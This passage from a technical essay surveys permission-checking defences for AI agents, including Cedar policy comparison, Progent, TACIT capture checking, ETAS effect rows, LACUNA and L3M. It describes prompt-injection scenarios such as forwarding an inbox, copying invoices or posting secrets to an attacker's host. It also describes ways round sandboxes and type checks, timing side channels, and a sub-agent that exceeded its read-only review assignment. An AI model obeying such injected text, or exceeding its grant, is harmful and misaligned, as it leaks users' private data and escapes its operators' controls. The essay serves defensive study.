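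In this product, "overly permissive" thus means only that, for some action, the policies allow every well-formed request. PolicyLayer's *policy_generation_list_assets*, a third-party listing of AgentCore's functions, lists the findings for generated policies, and the relevant one is called `ALLOW_ALL`. This is the "everything of a kind" yardstick, with the schema defining the kinds.

### Comparing two policies

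The same machinery can detect much more if someone gives it a second policy to compare with the first. The open-source Cedar tools run the search in both directions, and the two answers give four possible results:

| New version allows something the old one doesn't | Old version allows something the new one doesn't | Result |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | equivalent |
| yes | no | more permissive |
| no | yes | less permissive |
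| yes | yes | incomparable |

People are bad at judging by eye whether an edit makes a policy more permissive. In an example from AWS, a policy allows bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless they include a limited edition. An administrator adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. This narrows the exception and so widens the permission, though adding a condition looks like tightening the policy. A discount on an order for 73 items of a limited edition was forbidden before and is now allowed. The comparison reports the new version as more permissive for discounts and equivalent for refunds.

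It is just as easy to make a policy too restrictive by mistake. AWS describes a photo-sharing application whose single policy lets people see their own photos and everyone's public ones. A developer splits it into three simpler policies, one of which forbids access to private photos. The comparison shows that the new policies are less permissive, because owners can no longer see their own private photos.

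The second policy can be a ceiling instead of an old version. Cedar's command-line tool has an `Implies` check, which determines whether one set of policies allows only what another allows, and the documentation of Cedar's symbolic compiler lists a variant that also produces a counterexample. If the firm writes its rule about email in Cedar, the check will reject the broad invoice grant. It would also catch "at least 1" if the firm had a ceiling that allowed discounts only for 50 or more items. AgentCore's documented checks do not require a ceiling when someone creates a policy.

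A firm can also impose a ceiling without comparing anything, by writing a forbid that covers every message whose recipient is not on the list. A forbid overrides any permit, so no permit can exceed the ceiling, however broad it is. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this principle for Redpanda, a data company. The owner of a data source writes a policy that sets the maximum, and whoever builds an agent can write a second policy that only narrows it. In 3,621 trials with simulated business software, the share of runs in which protected data reached the agent or a forbidden action went through fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The agents also fulfilled fewer requests, 60.9% compared with 79.1%. The system also filters and masks the tools' responses, so these figures do not measure the effect of the ceiling alone.

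Millstone and colleagues write that, given an accurate schema, Cedar's tools could find conflicts, useless rules and complete denials in such policies. They add that these checks do not cover what the organisation intended, which means a person still has to choose the right ceiling.

### Progent

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a research system, makes the comparison while the agent is working. Its policy language is much like Cedar, with rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments, and it blocks calls that match no rule. A type checker compares the operations in each rule with the types of the arguments, and a solver warns the author if two rules for the same tool can apply to the same call. The main difference from AgentCore is that a language model writes the rules for each task and revises them as the agent learns more. A solver then classifies each revision.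 In the paper's running example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice.

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes to allow reading email, looking up Slack details and posting to Slack. The solver classifies this as an expansion, so it needs approval.
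3. The agent learns the user's Slack name, and the model restricts posting to that name. This is a narrowing, and it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model falls for it and proposes to allow `send_email`, the solver classifies the change as another expansion, and the approver can refuse.

Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee "monotonic confinement", meaning that the set of calls open to the agent can only shrink unless somebody approves an expansion. They define an expansion as a policy that allows a strictly larger set of calls, and treat everything else as a narrowing. This leaves it unclear how Progent handles a revision that replaces one recipient with another, which is neither an expansion nor a narrowing because each version allows a message that the other doesn't. Cedar's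 tools would classify the two versions as incomparable. The guarantee holds only if Progent sends such revisions for approval too.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of tasks with injected instructions. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of their legitimate tasks as before. A simpler defence, in which a model picks the tools for a task but doesn't limit their arguments, let more attacks succeed and left more legitimate tasks unfinished, because it could only allow or remove whole tools. This is some of the best evidence that rules about arguments are worth adding.

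The results provide less evidence about the solver, because in the main runs Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The solver's verdicts therefore blocked nothing, and the improvement came from the rules that the model wrote and from checking each call against them. When they refused every expansion, attacks succeeded somewhat less often. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but Shi and colleagues assumed that this reviewer would never allow unrestricted payments or approve a malicious address. Only 6% of revisions were expansions, which suggests that reviewing them would take little effort, but the figure does not show how many requests a user would face per task.

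Most of these runs used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is easily fooled by injected instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded in only 6.8% of cases without Progent and 0.5% with it.

Progent compares each revised policy with the previous one, so it cannot detect a first policy that is already too broad. In three of the four configurations that Shi and colleagues tested, the first policy took effect without review. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved attack tools that the model had included in its rules and whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within what the task needs, such as persuading a travel agent to book one legitimate hotel instead of another.

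### Long policies and changing tools

South and colleagues list three drawbacks of structured permission languages. The languages suit resources, which can be listed and grouped, better than open-ended tasks. Policies become long and complicated when there are many resources and tasks. A policy also usually fits only one environment, so someone has to rewrite it for the next. South and colleagues still regard such languages as the foundation of access control for agents, because a conventional program can reliably enforce a rule about a directory.

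AgentCore eases some of this by generating the schema, which saves work, and by comparing versions, which makes a long policy safer to edit. But a policy still depends on one environment. If the firm moves to a mail service where the recipient field is named `to`, the policy about Alice no longer works. Validating it against the new schema reveals the problem, but somebody still has to write the new rule. Open-ended tasks are a harder problem, since no schema contains an action called "prepare the accounts".

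A proof about a policy may also no longer hold after someone adds a rule. Gheorghiu (2026), in *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies*, argues that existing tools assume a complete policy. His examples include Zelkova, which Amazon uses to check access to stored data with an SMT solver, and Margrave, which compares versions of policies in an older language. Such tools have to restart their analysis whenever someone adds a rule. To establish that a property will hold whichever way a pending decision goes, they have to try each possibility.

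Gheorghiu defines a property as robust if it holds for a policy and for every extension of it. In his example, conference organisers have not yet decided whether Alice, Bob or Carol will be chair, but they want to be sure that the chair cannot review a certain paper. If the rules guarantee this for each candidate, in every extension of the policy, the organisers can rely on it before they appoint anyone. If Dave then becomes a candidate, they only have to check Dave. A policy has infinitely many extensions, but Gheorghiu proves that checking whether a property is robust reduces to a search for a proof in a logic programming language, which a computer can carry out.

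The method assumes that people only add rules, and that whatever follows from a policy still follows after an addition. The second assumption fails in Cedar, because a new forbid can take away something that an earlier permit allowed. However, a request that satisfies a forbid will stay denied, whatever policies are added, until someone edits or removes that forbid. If a request is denied only because no permit covers it, a later permit could allow it. The narrow invoice grant keeps the assistant away from the payroll only in this weaker way, so a firm that cares about the payroll should explicitly forbid access to it, even though the forbid changes nothing at first.

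A grant can grow even if no one adds or edits a policy. A Cedar policy can leave the action open, for example by permitting platinum customers to do everything. The check for policies that allow every request does not flag this policy, because it applies only to platinum customers. If someone later connects a payment tool to the gateway, the policy covers that tool too. Comparing the policy with its previous version would not reveal the new access, because the text has not changed.

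## Permissions written into the types of a program

A Cedar policy is separate from the calls it governs, and the gateway can apply it only when a call arrives. If the agent instead writes a short program that reads the invoices, adds them up and sends the total, a checker can examine every step before the program runs. Compilers for typed languages do something similar when they reject a program that adds a number to a list. With a suitable type system, a compiler can also reject a program that uses authority its type does not declare.

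A type checker compares code with the grant, so it provides evidence for $E \subseteq G$, at least for what the agent does through code. Policy analysis does not settle this half of $E \subseteq G \subseteq Y$.

### Capture sets

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, an MCP server that compiles and runs an agent's code instead of giving the agent ordinary tools. The code is written in Scala, a general-purpose programming language. A capability in TACIT is an ordinary program value, such as a handle on a file, and code can use the file only through that value. Object capabilities of this kind go back decades. Capture checking, a newer and still experimental feature of Scala 3, records in a value's type which capabilities the value can use.

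Suppose `f` is a handle on a file. The function `(s: String) => f.write(s)` takes some text and writes it to that file. Capture checking gives it the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `Unit` means the function returns no useful value and `{f}` is its capture set. A function with an empty capture set, written `String -> Unit`, is pure, meaning it cannot write to a file, contact a server or cause any other effect that needs a capability.

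The compiler accepts a value wherever the declared capture set is at least as large as the value's own:

$$A \;<:\; A^{\{f\}} \;<:\; A^{\{f,\,g\}}$$

Here $<:$ means "can stand in for". A declaration can therefore list more than the code uses, but not less. Code that uses only `f` passes if its declaration lists `f` and `g`, but code that uses both fails if its declaration lists only `f`.

TACIT uses pure functions to protect secrets. When the agent's code reads a file from a folder marked as classified, it gets a `Classified[String]` instead of plain text. The main operation on this type, `map`, applies a function to the hidden text and wraps the result again, and it accepts only pure functions. The code can therefore count the words in a secret contract but cannot copy the contract into another file. If the code prints a classified value, the agent receives asterisks and the user's terminal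 shows the real text. A second model that the user trusts, with no tools, can summarise classified text, and its summary stays wrapped.

Capture sets also limit how long access lasts. To open a directory, a program calls `requestFileSystem` with a block of code, and the file system capability is valid only inside that block. The agent might try to keep access after the block ends by returning a function that reads a file later. The compiler rejects such a program because the function's type would have to mention the capability, and the type of the block's result cannot refer to something that exists only inside the block.

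### The invoice task in typed form

Whoever sets up the invoice assistant could give it this interface, leaving out the declarations that mark sending as an effect:

```
trait NovemberInvoices:
  def invoices: Classified[List[String]]
  def sendTotalToAlice(cents: Classified[Int]): Unit
```

The agent would then write something like this, where `amountDue` is a pure function of its own that finds the amount in one invoice:

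```
val total = invoices.map(texts => texts.map(amountDue).sum)
sendTotalToAlice(total)
```

Suppose the assistant also has a handle called `notes` on a file that the whole office can read, and the small print in an invoice persuades it to copy the invoices there:

```
invoices.map(texts => { notes.write(texts.head); 0 })
```

The function captures `notes`, so it is not pure and the program does not compile. A policy that judges each call separately would allow both calls, because the assistant may read invoices and write notes. Odersky and colleagues make the same criticism of sandboxes, since the read and the write can both be legitimate when the leak is the flow of data between them.

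The interface also permits less than the narrow grant from the first section, which let the assistant send Alice the full text of every invoice. Here the assistant can send only a number, though a hostile agent could still hide about four characters in it or send a wrong total.

Now suppose that the person who wrote the interface had been in a hurry:

```
trait Office:
  def readFile(path: String): Classified[String]
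  def send(to: String, text: Classified[String]): Unit
```

With small changes, the honest program compiles against this interface too. So does a program that reads the payroll and sends it to a stranger, because the payroll's path and the stranger's address are both strings, and `send` accepts classified text. The compiler checks the agent's code against the interface, but it has no specification to check the interface against. Odersky and colleagues expect people to review these interfaces before the agent starts. They argue that typed signatures are easier to review than the JSON descriptions that usually come with tools, which seems right for a two-line interface.

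### What the guarantee depends on

Odersky and colleagues treat the agent's model, all the code it writes and everything it reads as hostile. They trust the Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the runtime that executes the code, and the second model, if there is one. The library has to use features that the agent's code may not, such as direct access to the disk. A programmer marks the parts of the library that use these features as safe, and the compiler accepts this without checking.

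Type casts and reflection (code that inspects and manipulates other code while it runs) could make the compiler lose track of a capability, so agent code has to compile in a restricted "safe mode" that forbids them. There are machine-checked proofs for the basic capture-checking system, but Odersky and colleagues say it would take a further argument to show that safe mode provides its promised guarantees.

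The software was also less finished than the design. An early README on the group's GitHub account, lampepfl's *TACIT*, describes a validator that enforced the safe subset by searching the agent's code for forbidden patterns. Searching program text this way has some of the weaknesses of matching patterns in shell commands. Glama's *TACIT*, a copy of a later README in a directory of MCP servers, lists the compiler's own safe mode as on by default, in addition to the validator.

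All this applies only to code that goes through TACIT. Both READMEs recommend switching off the agent's built-in tools for files, commands and the web. If the user forgets, the agent can read the payroll with its ordinary file tool, without any check by the compiler.

### Experiments with TACIT

To test the protection, Odersky and colleagues gave an agent a sample software project with a folder of secrets, including API keys and classified documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections and added 11 requests in which the user tries to extract secrets, directly or by posing as someone with authority. Each model went through 131 trials with the secrets wrapped in `Classified` and 131 with them as plain text. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

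With the wrapper, no secret leaked in any trial for either model. Without it, 98.5% of trials were secure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 91.6% for MiniMax M2.5. Sonnet resisted all 120 injections, and its two failures came from users posing as someone else. MiniMax leaked secrets in 3 of the injection trials and 8 of the 11 malicious requests.

Zero failures in 131 trials alone is compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%. The type system gives a better reason to expect no failures, because its rules do not depend on which model wrote the code. The wrapper did not make the agents less useful in this test. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with it and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet's gap is partly an artifact, because without the wrapper Sonnet often ran out of time or turns, or stopped to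 warn the user about an injection.

Models have seen little Scala with capture checking, so they might have been bad at writing it. Odersky and colleagues compared typed programs with ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems from GitHub:

| Model and benchmark | Tool calls | Typed programs |
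|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, airline | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, retail | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5, airline | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5, retail | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, airline | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, retail | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, SWE-bench Lite | 43.3% | 41.7% |

The drop on SWE-bench Lite is five problems out of 300. On τ²-bench, between 0.32% and 7.93% of programs needed a retry, depending on the model and domain, and those programs needed 1.06 to 1.39 retries on average. The compiler takes less than a second per program once it has warmed up, so the typed style adds little overhead.

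They also ported AgentDojo, the set of tasks with injected instructions on which Shi and colleagues tested Progent, and compared their approach with CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks where data came from while a program runs. Across 963 injection trials per model, no attack succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one counted as a success with o4-mini. In that trial, the user asked for hotel A, and an injected review recommended hotel B. The agent booked hotel A but quoted the review, and the attack was counted as a success because hotel B's name appeared in the output.

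Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's task completion rate as comparable to CaMeL's. That is generous for o4-mini, which completed fewer tasks with TACIT in all four domains, including 52.9% of office tasks compared with 81.4% with CaMeL. Results with Gemini were mixed, and in travel it completed 64.3% of tasks with TACIT but only 1.4% with CaMeL.

These experiments give good evidence that an agent's code stays inside a grant, but they do not test whether the grant is the right size. In the airline tasks, for example, the agent's interface includes `cancelReservation(reservationId: String)`, which accepts the number of any reservation. The airline's rules about who may cancel what are in the prompt, as they are for an agent with ordinary tools, so a program that cancels the wrong passenger's flight still compiles.

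In the banking part of AgentDojo, the function `sendMoney` takes any recipient and any amount, and its published signature does not mention a capability. The agent's instructions warn that side effects inside functions passed to `map` run immediately, and advise it to put "commits" where it wants them to happen. This suggests that the compiler would accept a payment inside a function mapped over classified data. If so, the attacks on the bank failed mainly because the agent's model never read the injected text, not because a type ruled out the payment.

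### Who chooses the directory

The function that opens a directory is a good test of how far types limit a grant, because Odersky and colleagues present the library as enforcing least privilege. Its signature is:

```
def requestFileSystem[T](root: String)
  (op: FileSystem^ => T)(using IOCapability): T
```

The last part requires a general capability for input and output, so code cannot open a directory from inside a pure function. The type of `op` keeps the file system inside the block. The agent's code supplies the directory, `root`, as a string, so the type allows `"/"`, the top of the whole disk, as well as `"invoices/november"`. Inside the block, the library rejects any path outside `root`, but this check happens at runtime and relies on the `root` the agent chose.

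An agent can therefore use this function to restrict itself, which helps against accidents, but a confused or hostile agent can ask for everything. The options in lampepfl's early README let the operator mark paths as classified and block file commands, but none sets an outer limit on `root`.

The later README, according to Glama's copy, includes a ceiling of the kind described earlier. The operator can list allowed roots, and TACIT refuses a request for any directory outside them, after following any symbolic links (files that point to another location). A runtime check on a string enforces this limit. If the operator doesn't set it, the limit is the directory in which the server was started. If someone at the firm starts the server at the top of the shared drive, the assistant can open all 400 files, including the payroll, unless the payroll matches a pattern for classified paths. The default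 patterns cover paths like `.ssh` and `.env`, where programmers keep keys and passwords, so `payroll.csv` would come back as plain text.

The same README documents weaker defaults for the network. Code names the hosts it will contact, and the operator can add a list that every host must match. Without that list, the agent's code can reach any host it names. The later version also has a function that posts a classified text to a permitted host and returns the reply in wrapped form. As documented, an injected instruction could get the agent to name an attacker's server, read a classified file and post it there, and every step would have the right type. An operator can prevent this by setting the list.

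Classified files also need protection from being overwritten. Code can wrap any value as classified and write it to a classified path, so an agent could replace the file that controls who may log in to the machine. According to the README, the mechanism "protects confidentiality, not integrity". A setting makes classified files read-only, but by default the agent may write to them.

### External commands and side channels

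The guarantee also weakens when the agent's code starts another program. The compiler checks the Scala code but not `python` or `git`, so the agent can do whatever those programs allow. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend allowing only specific safe commands, such as `git diff` and the Scala build tool `sbt`, and adding a sandbox where security is critical.

Their examples show how difficult it is to choose such a list. The library's list holds command names, and the arguments come separately, so allowing `git` in order to run `git diff` would seem to allow `git push` as well. `sbt` runs build code stored in the project, so if the agent can edit that code, permission to run `sbt` amounts to permission to run anything.

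A pure function can also leak information through its running time. Odersky and colleagues describe an agent that makes a function run longer if the secret has some property, and learns one bit from the delay. Repeating this with other properties would reveal a longer secret bit by bit. They place timing, and whether a program finishes, outside the system's scope. Most firms would probably accept that risk for invoices, but perhaps not for a short, valuable secret such as a key. They also exclude errors of reasoning, so a program that omits one of the twelve invoices still counts as safe.

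### Effects and their order

A type can list the kinds of operation a function may request, instead of tracking values that carry authority. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a language built around such lists. In one of the incidents that motivated it, an OpenAI Codex sub-agent was assigned to review a code change without changing anything, but it generated an unrelated image and saved it outside the project. The project's files were unchanged, so someone who checked only those files would have thought the review had been read-only.

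In ETAS, a function's signature includes a row of effects. A tool that reads source files has the row `![Repo.read]`, and a function that asks for approval and then applies a patch has `![Approval.request, Repo.apply]`. A caller can see from the signature which operations may reach the outside world. Developers can also write separate specifications and have the compiler check the code against them. Tan and colleagues give two for a code-review workflow:

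```
spec ReviewOnly = +Agentic.infer & +Repo.read;
spec ApprovedApply = Approval.request >> Repo.apply;
```

The reviewer may call the model and read files, and an approval request must come before any request to apply a patch. If the compiler can prove that every path through the program complies, no runtime check is needed. Otherwise, the compiler leaves a monitor in the program that tracks the sequence of requests and blocks any that would break the rule.

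The rules also cover requests that have no real effect. During a dry run, a handler can intercept `Repo.apply` and continue without changing any files. In most effect systems, the operation would disappear from the function's type. ETAS removes it from the row but keeps it in a separate summary of everything the code may request, and checks the specifications against that summary. A reviewer that tries to apply a patch in a dry run therefore still violates `ReviewOnly`, and the developer finds out before someone removes the handler. Tan and colleagues report that ETAS enforced its contracts without a mismatch in their compiler tests and in coding scenarios they wrote in the language.

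The compiler accepts an overbroad declaration because the row is an upper bound, so a reviewer that only reads will type-check with `![Repo.read, Repo.apply]`. A specification such as `ReviewOnly` can catch a reviewer that requests more than the specification allows, but the compiler also accepts an overbroad specification.

Effect rows also omit the resources that operations act on. The formal version of ETAS identifies an operation by its name and type arguments. A path is an ordinary value, so the row doesn't include it. A function that reads November's invoices has the same row as one that reads the whole drive, with one read operation in it.

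The ordering rule requires only that an approval request come before the first request to apply a patch. Any sequence is allowed after that, so one approval request is enough for a hundred patches. The rule also doesn't require the person to say yes. In the example, an ordinary `if` checks the answer, and a program without the `if` would satisfy `ApprovedApply` even when the person said no. Tan and colleagues leave the final decision to the host system, which must check permission and consent before it commits a write.

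### Permission from position in a program

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with TACIT, avoids a separate declaration. A developer writes a Scala program and puts the call `agent[T](task)` wherever the model should do something. `T` is the type of result the program needs there, and `task` is an instruction in English. When the program reaches the call, the model writes code for it, and the compiler checks that code as if the developer had written it at that point. The code may use whatever variables and functions are in scope there.

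The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, the program holds a balance of 100 and prompts the model for code that subtracts 50 and returns the new balance. The model's code subtracts correctly but returns a sentence instead of a number. Since the code does not compile, none of it runs, and the balance is still 100 when the model tries again. In a language that caught the error only at run time, the subtraction would already have happened, and a second attempt would have left the balance at 0.

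With capture checking on, the type of a tool that has effects includes the capability the tool needs, and code can use the tool only if that capability is in scope. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the scope is the agent's permission set. They try to limit what the model can do when injected text influences it, not to prevent that influence.

This makes it easy to grant too much. Suppose a program opens the payroll in its first lines and handles invoices further down. If the developer puts the `agent` call for November's total in the invoice section, the payroll is still in scope, and the model can write code that uses it and passes the type checker. Nobody wrote a permission for the payroll, so a reviewer has no line in the program where they could notice the grant. To narrow it, the developer has to move the call or close the payroll first. The model's code can also make `agent` calls,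 which get everything that was in scope for the first call plus whatever the code has created since.

A narrow result type helps somewhat. If `T` is `Int`, the call has to return an integer, but the code can still use any other tool in scope before it returns.

LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 tasks on τ²-bench, about the same as an ordinary agent. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the generated programs. That figure includes all compile errors, so it measures how well the model writes Scala, not how often it tries to exceed its permissions.

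### Tokens from a human's grant

A type checker can compare a declaration with a grant only if the system has one. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that always does. L3M is a runtime for agents written in Lean, the language in which Torlak proved the Cedar analyses correct. A person gives the first agent its grant. When an agent starts, L3M creates a token for each authority in its grant, such as a directory or a network allowance. Every operation on files, processes or the network takes a token as an argument, so code without the right token cannot express the call.

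Agents in L3M can write their own tools. An agent that repeatedly reads every file in a folder to find unfinished work can turn those steps into a Lean program, which L3M then offers as a new tool. The program's type lists the tokens it needs, so a person can read the type as a permission request without reading the program. L3M admits the program only under the agent's existing grant.

Eisenach and colleagues prove several properties of the checks. When an agent starts another agent, the new agent's grant cannot exceed its own, and so on down the tree:

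$$G_{\text{child}} \subseteq G_{\text{parent}} \subseteq \dots \subseteq G_{\text{root}}$$

Another theorem states that a file tool cannot name a path that climbs out of the agent's directories, which rules out `invoices/november/../../payroll.csv`. The proof covers only the text of the path; L3M checks symbolic links at runtime. The theorems have stated limits. The build process prevents agents from forging tokens, but this is not proved. If someone later changes a grant, the new grant must stay within the issuer's grant, but it doesn't have to stay within every grant above that one.

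L3M therefore catches an overbroad request only when it exceeds the grant above it. If the invoice assistant's grant covers only the November folder and it writes a program that requests the whole drive, L3M refuses the request. If the assistant's grant covers the whole drive, the same program passes, even if it reads only twelve files. A person could notice the mismatch by comparing the program's type with its purpose. At the top of the tree, there is nothing to compare the person's own grant with, so all the inclusions above remain true even if $G_{\text{root}}$ is the entire disk.

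L3M also addresses the problem with `sbt`. An agent may edit a Makefile, which is a similar file of build instructions, but may not run the new version until a person approves it. The approval covers only the exact bytes the person read, so any later edit cancels it.

### Conditions inside types

Most of the types so far are too coarse to describe the invoice grant, because a path is just a string and a quantity just a number. Refinement types attach a condition to an ordinary type. The type $\{\, n : \mathrm{Int} \mid n \geq 50 \,\}$ contains the integers that are at least 50, and $\{\, r : \mathrm{String} \mid r = \texttt{"alice@example.com"} \,\}$ contains one address. If a skill's script calls `send_email` with an argument of the second type, the checker has to prove that the recipient is Alice on every execution path, usually with an SMT solver.

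With such a type, the discount tool from the previous section could declare that quantities start at 1. A checker could then detect that a permission for "at least 1" allows every possible order.

One refinement type can stand in for another if its condition implies the other's:

$$\{\, x : T \mid p(x) \,\} <: \{\, x : T \mid q(x) \,\} \quad \text{if} \quad p(x) \Rightarrow q(x) \text{ for every } x$$

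This is the comparison $G \subseteq Y$ again, with $p$ as the declared permission and $q$ as the ceiling. If the firm writes $q$ as "staff or the accountant", the checker rejects a skill that declares it may write to anyone. Without $q$, a skill can declare the condition "true", which every address satisfies, and its script will type-check no matter whom it writes to.

Odersky and colleagues mention a proposal by Erik Meijer to write conditions that must hold before and after each step of an agent's workflow and have a solver check them. Someone has to write these conditions, which can be as long as a policy. Odersky and colleagues prefer capabilities, partly because precise specifications are often unavailable or impractical.

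Skills pose a further difficulty because much of a skill is not a program. In most of the public skills where Wu and colleagues confirmed excess actions, the actions came from written instructions. A sentence that tells the agent to send its weekly report to an outside account has no type. The checker can reject the action only when the model turns the sentence into code or a tool call, and only if the recipient's declared type excludes that account.

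## Checks on rights held together

A policy or type can restrict each call an agent makes and still allow a dangerous combination of calls. If the invoice assistant can both read the payroll and write to strangers, it can send them the payroll, and one line of injected text may be enough to make it do so. With only one of these rights, it would have either no way to send the payroll or nothing private to send.

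Several checks look at rights together, and they need different information:

| Check | What it rejects | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden set | a grant that contains every right in a listed set | the list, and labels on tools and data |
| Separation of duty | an arrangement in which one agent can do both halves of a sensitive job | a list of such jobs, and every agent's grant |
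| Path from a label to an outlet | a call that would carry labelled data to a forbidden destination | a record of which data went into which call |
| Limit on use | a call for which the agent has used up its permission | a counter for each permission |

### Forbidden sets of rights

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the firm's list of forbidden sets. The checker rejects a grant $G$ if

$$F \subseteq G \quad \text{for some } F \in \mathcal{F}$$

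A ceiling is a special case where every forbidden set has one member, since each request outside the ceiling is forbidden on its own. When a set has more than one member, the checker can detect a violation but can't determine which right to remove. For example, if a rule forbids combining payroll access with contact with strangers, removing either from the grant would satisfy the rule, and only someone who knows the task can choose which.

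Listing the forbidden sets by hand takes a lot of work. The GitHub credential in Parkinson and colleagues' example gave an agent about 40 tools. Forty tools make $\binom{40}{2} = 780$ pairs and $\binom{40}{3} = 9{,}880$ triples. A computer can go through all of them almost instantly, but someone first has to decide which are dangerous. At one minute each, reviewing the pairs would take 13 hours and the triples about 165 hours.

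Labels reduce this work. Someone can mark whether each tool reads private data, takes in untrusted text or sends anything out, which requires 120 judgments for 40 tools. Rules can then refer to the labels instead of to individual tools. If ten tools read private data and six others send things out, the rule "no private read with external send" forbids 60 pairs, and it will cover a new tool as soon as someone labels it. But if nobody marks one of those six tools as sending things out, the checker misses all ten of its forbidden pairs.

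Labels also simplify the solver's work. With $A(r)$ as the formula for what a set of policies allows, the rule forbids any grant for which the solver can find two requests such that

$$A(r_1) \land \mathit{Private}(r_1) \land A(r_2) \land \mathit{External}(r_2)$$

The first half of this formula contains only $r_1$ and the second half only $r_2$, so the solver can search for each separately. Cedar's tools already run this kind of search, and two such searches would be enough to check the rule if someone wrote the labels as conditions on a request.

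Phone security provides a precedent. *On lightweight mobile phone application certification* (2009) proposes Kirin, a service that checks Android apps at installation. Kirin compares each app's security configuration against rules, which are templates for undesirable properties. For example, a rule could reject any app that requests both the user's location and internet access. The rules are deliberately conservative and match the app's configuration rather than what its code does with the permissions, so a map app that needs both permissions would fail the location rule. For agents, *AgentCap* (2026) reports that a similar rule, called mutual exclusion, blocked both prohibited combinations in a controlled scenario.

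Separation of duty applies the same idea to several parties. In many firms, whoever enters a supplier's bill may not also approve the payment. A checker can enforce this for agents by testing each agent's grant for the forbidden pair of rights. But if one agent can read the payroll, another can write to strangers, and the two can exchange messages, together they can send payroll data to strangers. The checker should therefore test whether the union of their grants contains the forbidden pair, $F \subseteq G_1 \cup G_2$, which treats the two agents like one agent holding both rights. Splitting the rights helps more if the second party bases its decision on something the first cannot influence, such as when a person checks the original bill before approving the payment.

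### The rule applied to the invoices

The rule "no private read with external send" correctly rejects the broad invoice grant. Like the Agents Rule of Two, it also rejects the narrow one, although the task needs that combination. The firm has to add an exception to the rule, and the possible exceptions have different effects:

| Exception | Narrow grant | Broad grant | What a passing grant still allows |
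|---|---|---|---|
| None | rejected | rejected | |
| Mail to the accountant doesn't count as external | passes | rejected | sending Alice every invoice in full |
| A message that contains only a computed total doesn't count | rejected until a number replaces the free text | rejected | sending a total to any recipient in the grant |
| The message must contain only a total and go to the accountant | rejected until a number replaces the free text | rejected | sending Alice a total that omits an invoice |
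| A person approves each message | passes | passes | whatever the person fails to notice |

The exception for the accountant is the smallest change that lets the narrow grant pass and still rejects the broad one. It should name both the data and the recipient. Otherwise, a grant to read the payroll and write to Alice would also pass, although the firm may not want Alice to see salaries.

The exception for totals requires changing the grant itself, because the narrow grant allows a message with any text. The typed interface with `sendTotalToAlice` made that change by accepting only a number. Approval is the easiest exception to add, but it also lets the broad grant pass the check, so protection depends on whoever reads the messages. The existing limit of one message doesn't help, because all twelve invoices fit in one email.

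### One permission that contains many rights

So far, each permission has stood for one type of action, but a shell allows many. Suppose an assistant's only tool is a shell, which someone has labelled "runs commands". The checker looks for a private read and an external send, finds neither label, and passes the grant. Yet the assistant can read the payroll and upload it to a website with a single command. It can also delete the invoices, so a rule against combining private reads with deletion would miss this grant too.

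More accurate labeling would cover everything the shell can do. The shell would then have both the private and external labels, and the checker would reject it even though the grant contains only one permission. Rejection is correct for a shell with private files and an open network connection, but the same check would rule out most coding agents.

The firm can make the shell safer by running it in a sandbox with no network access, which justifies removing the shell's external label. The labelling is then correct only if the sandbox works, which the checker cannot test. If the assistant also has `send_email`, it again holds the forbidden pair of rights, because it can read the payroll through the shell and send it by email. The same problem arises with browsers and tools that start other agents, since either can give an agent many rights under one name.

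### Whether a right can spread

If agents can pass rights to each other, a checker that finds no forbidden set today might miss one that appears tomorrow. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether a program can determine in advance where a right may end up. They start with an access matrix like Anderson's and add commands that change it. A command tests for certain rights and, if they are present, carries out a fixed list of operations, which can enter or delete rights and create or destroy subjects (users or programs) and objects (such as files). In one example, Sam creates two files, Code and Data, then uses his rights as owner to let Joe execute Code and read Data.

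A command leaks a right if it adds that right to a cell that did not already contain it. A starting matrix is safe for the right if no sequence of commands can leak it. By this definition, Sam's grant to Joe is a leak, though a harmless one. To find out whether Joe could pass the right on, Harrison and colleagues suggest removing Sam and anyone Sam trusts from the matrix before testing it.

They prove that no algorithm can decide safety for every matrix and every set of commands. The proof uses the matrix to imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

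1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, which owns the subject for the next cell.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. The subject at the machine's current position also holds a right that represents the machine's state.
3. Each possible move of the machine becomes a command, which tests for the current state and symbol and replaces them with new ones.
4. If the machine moves past the last cell it has used, a command creates another subject.
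5. The right that represents the machine's final state enters the matrix only if the machine reaches that state.

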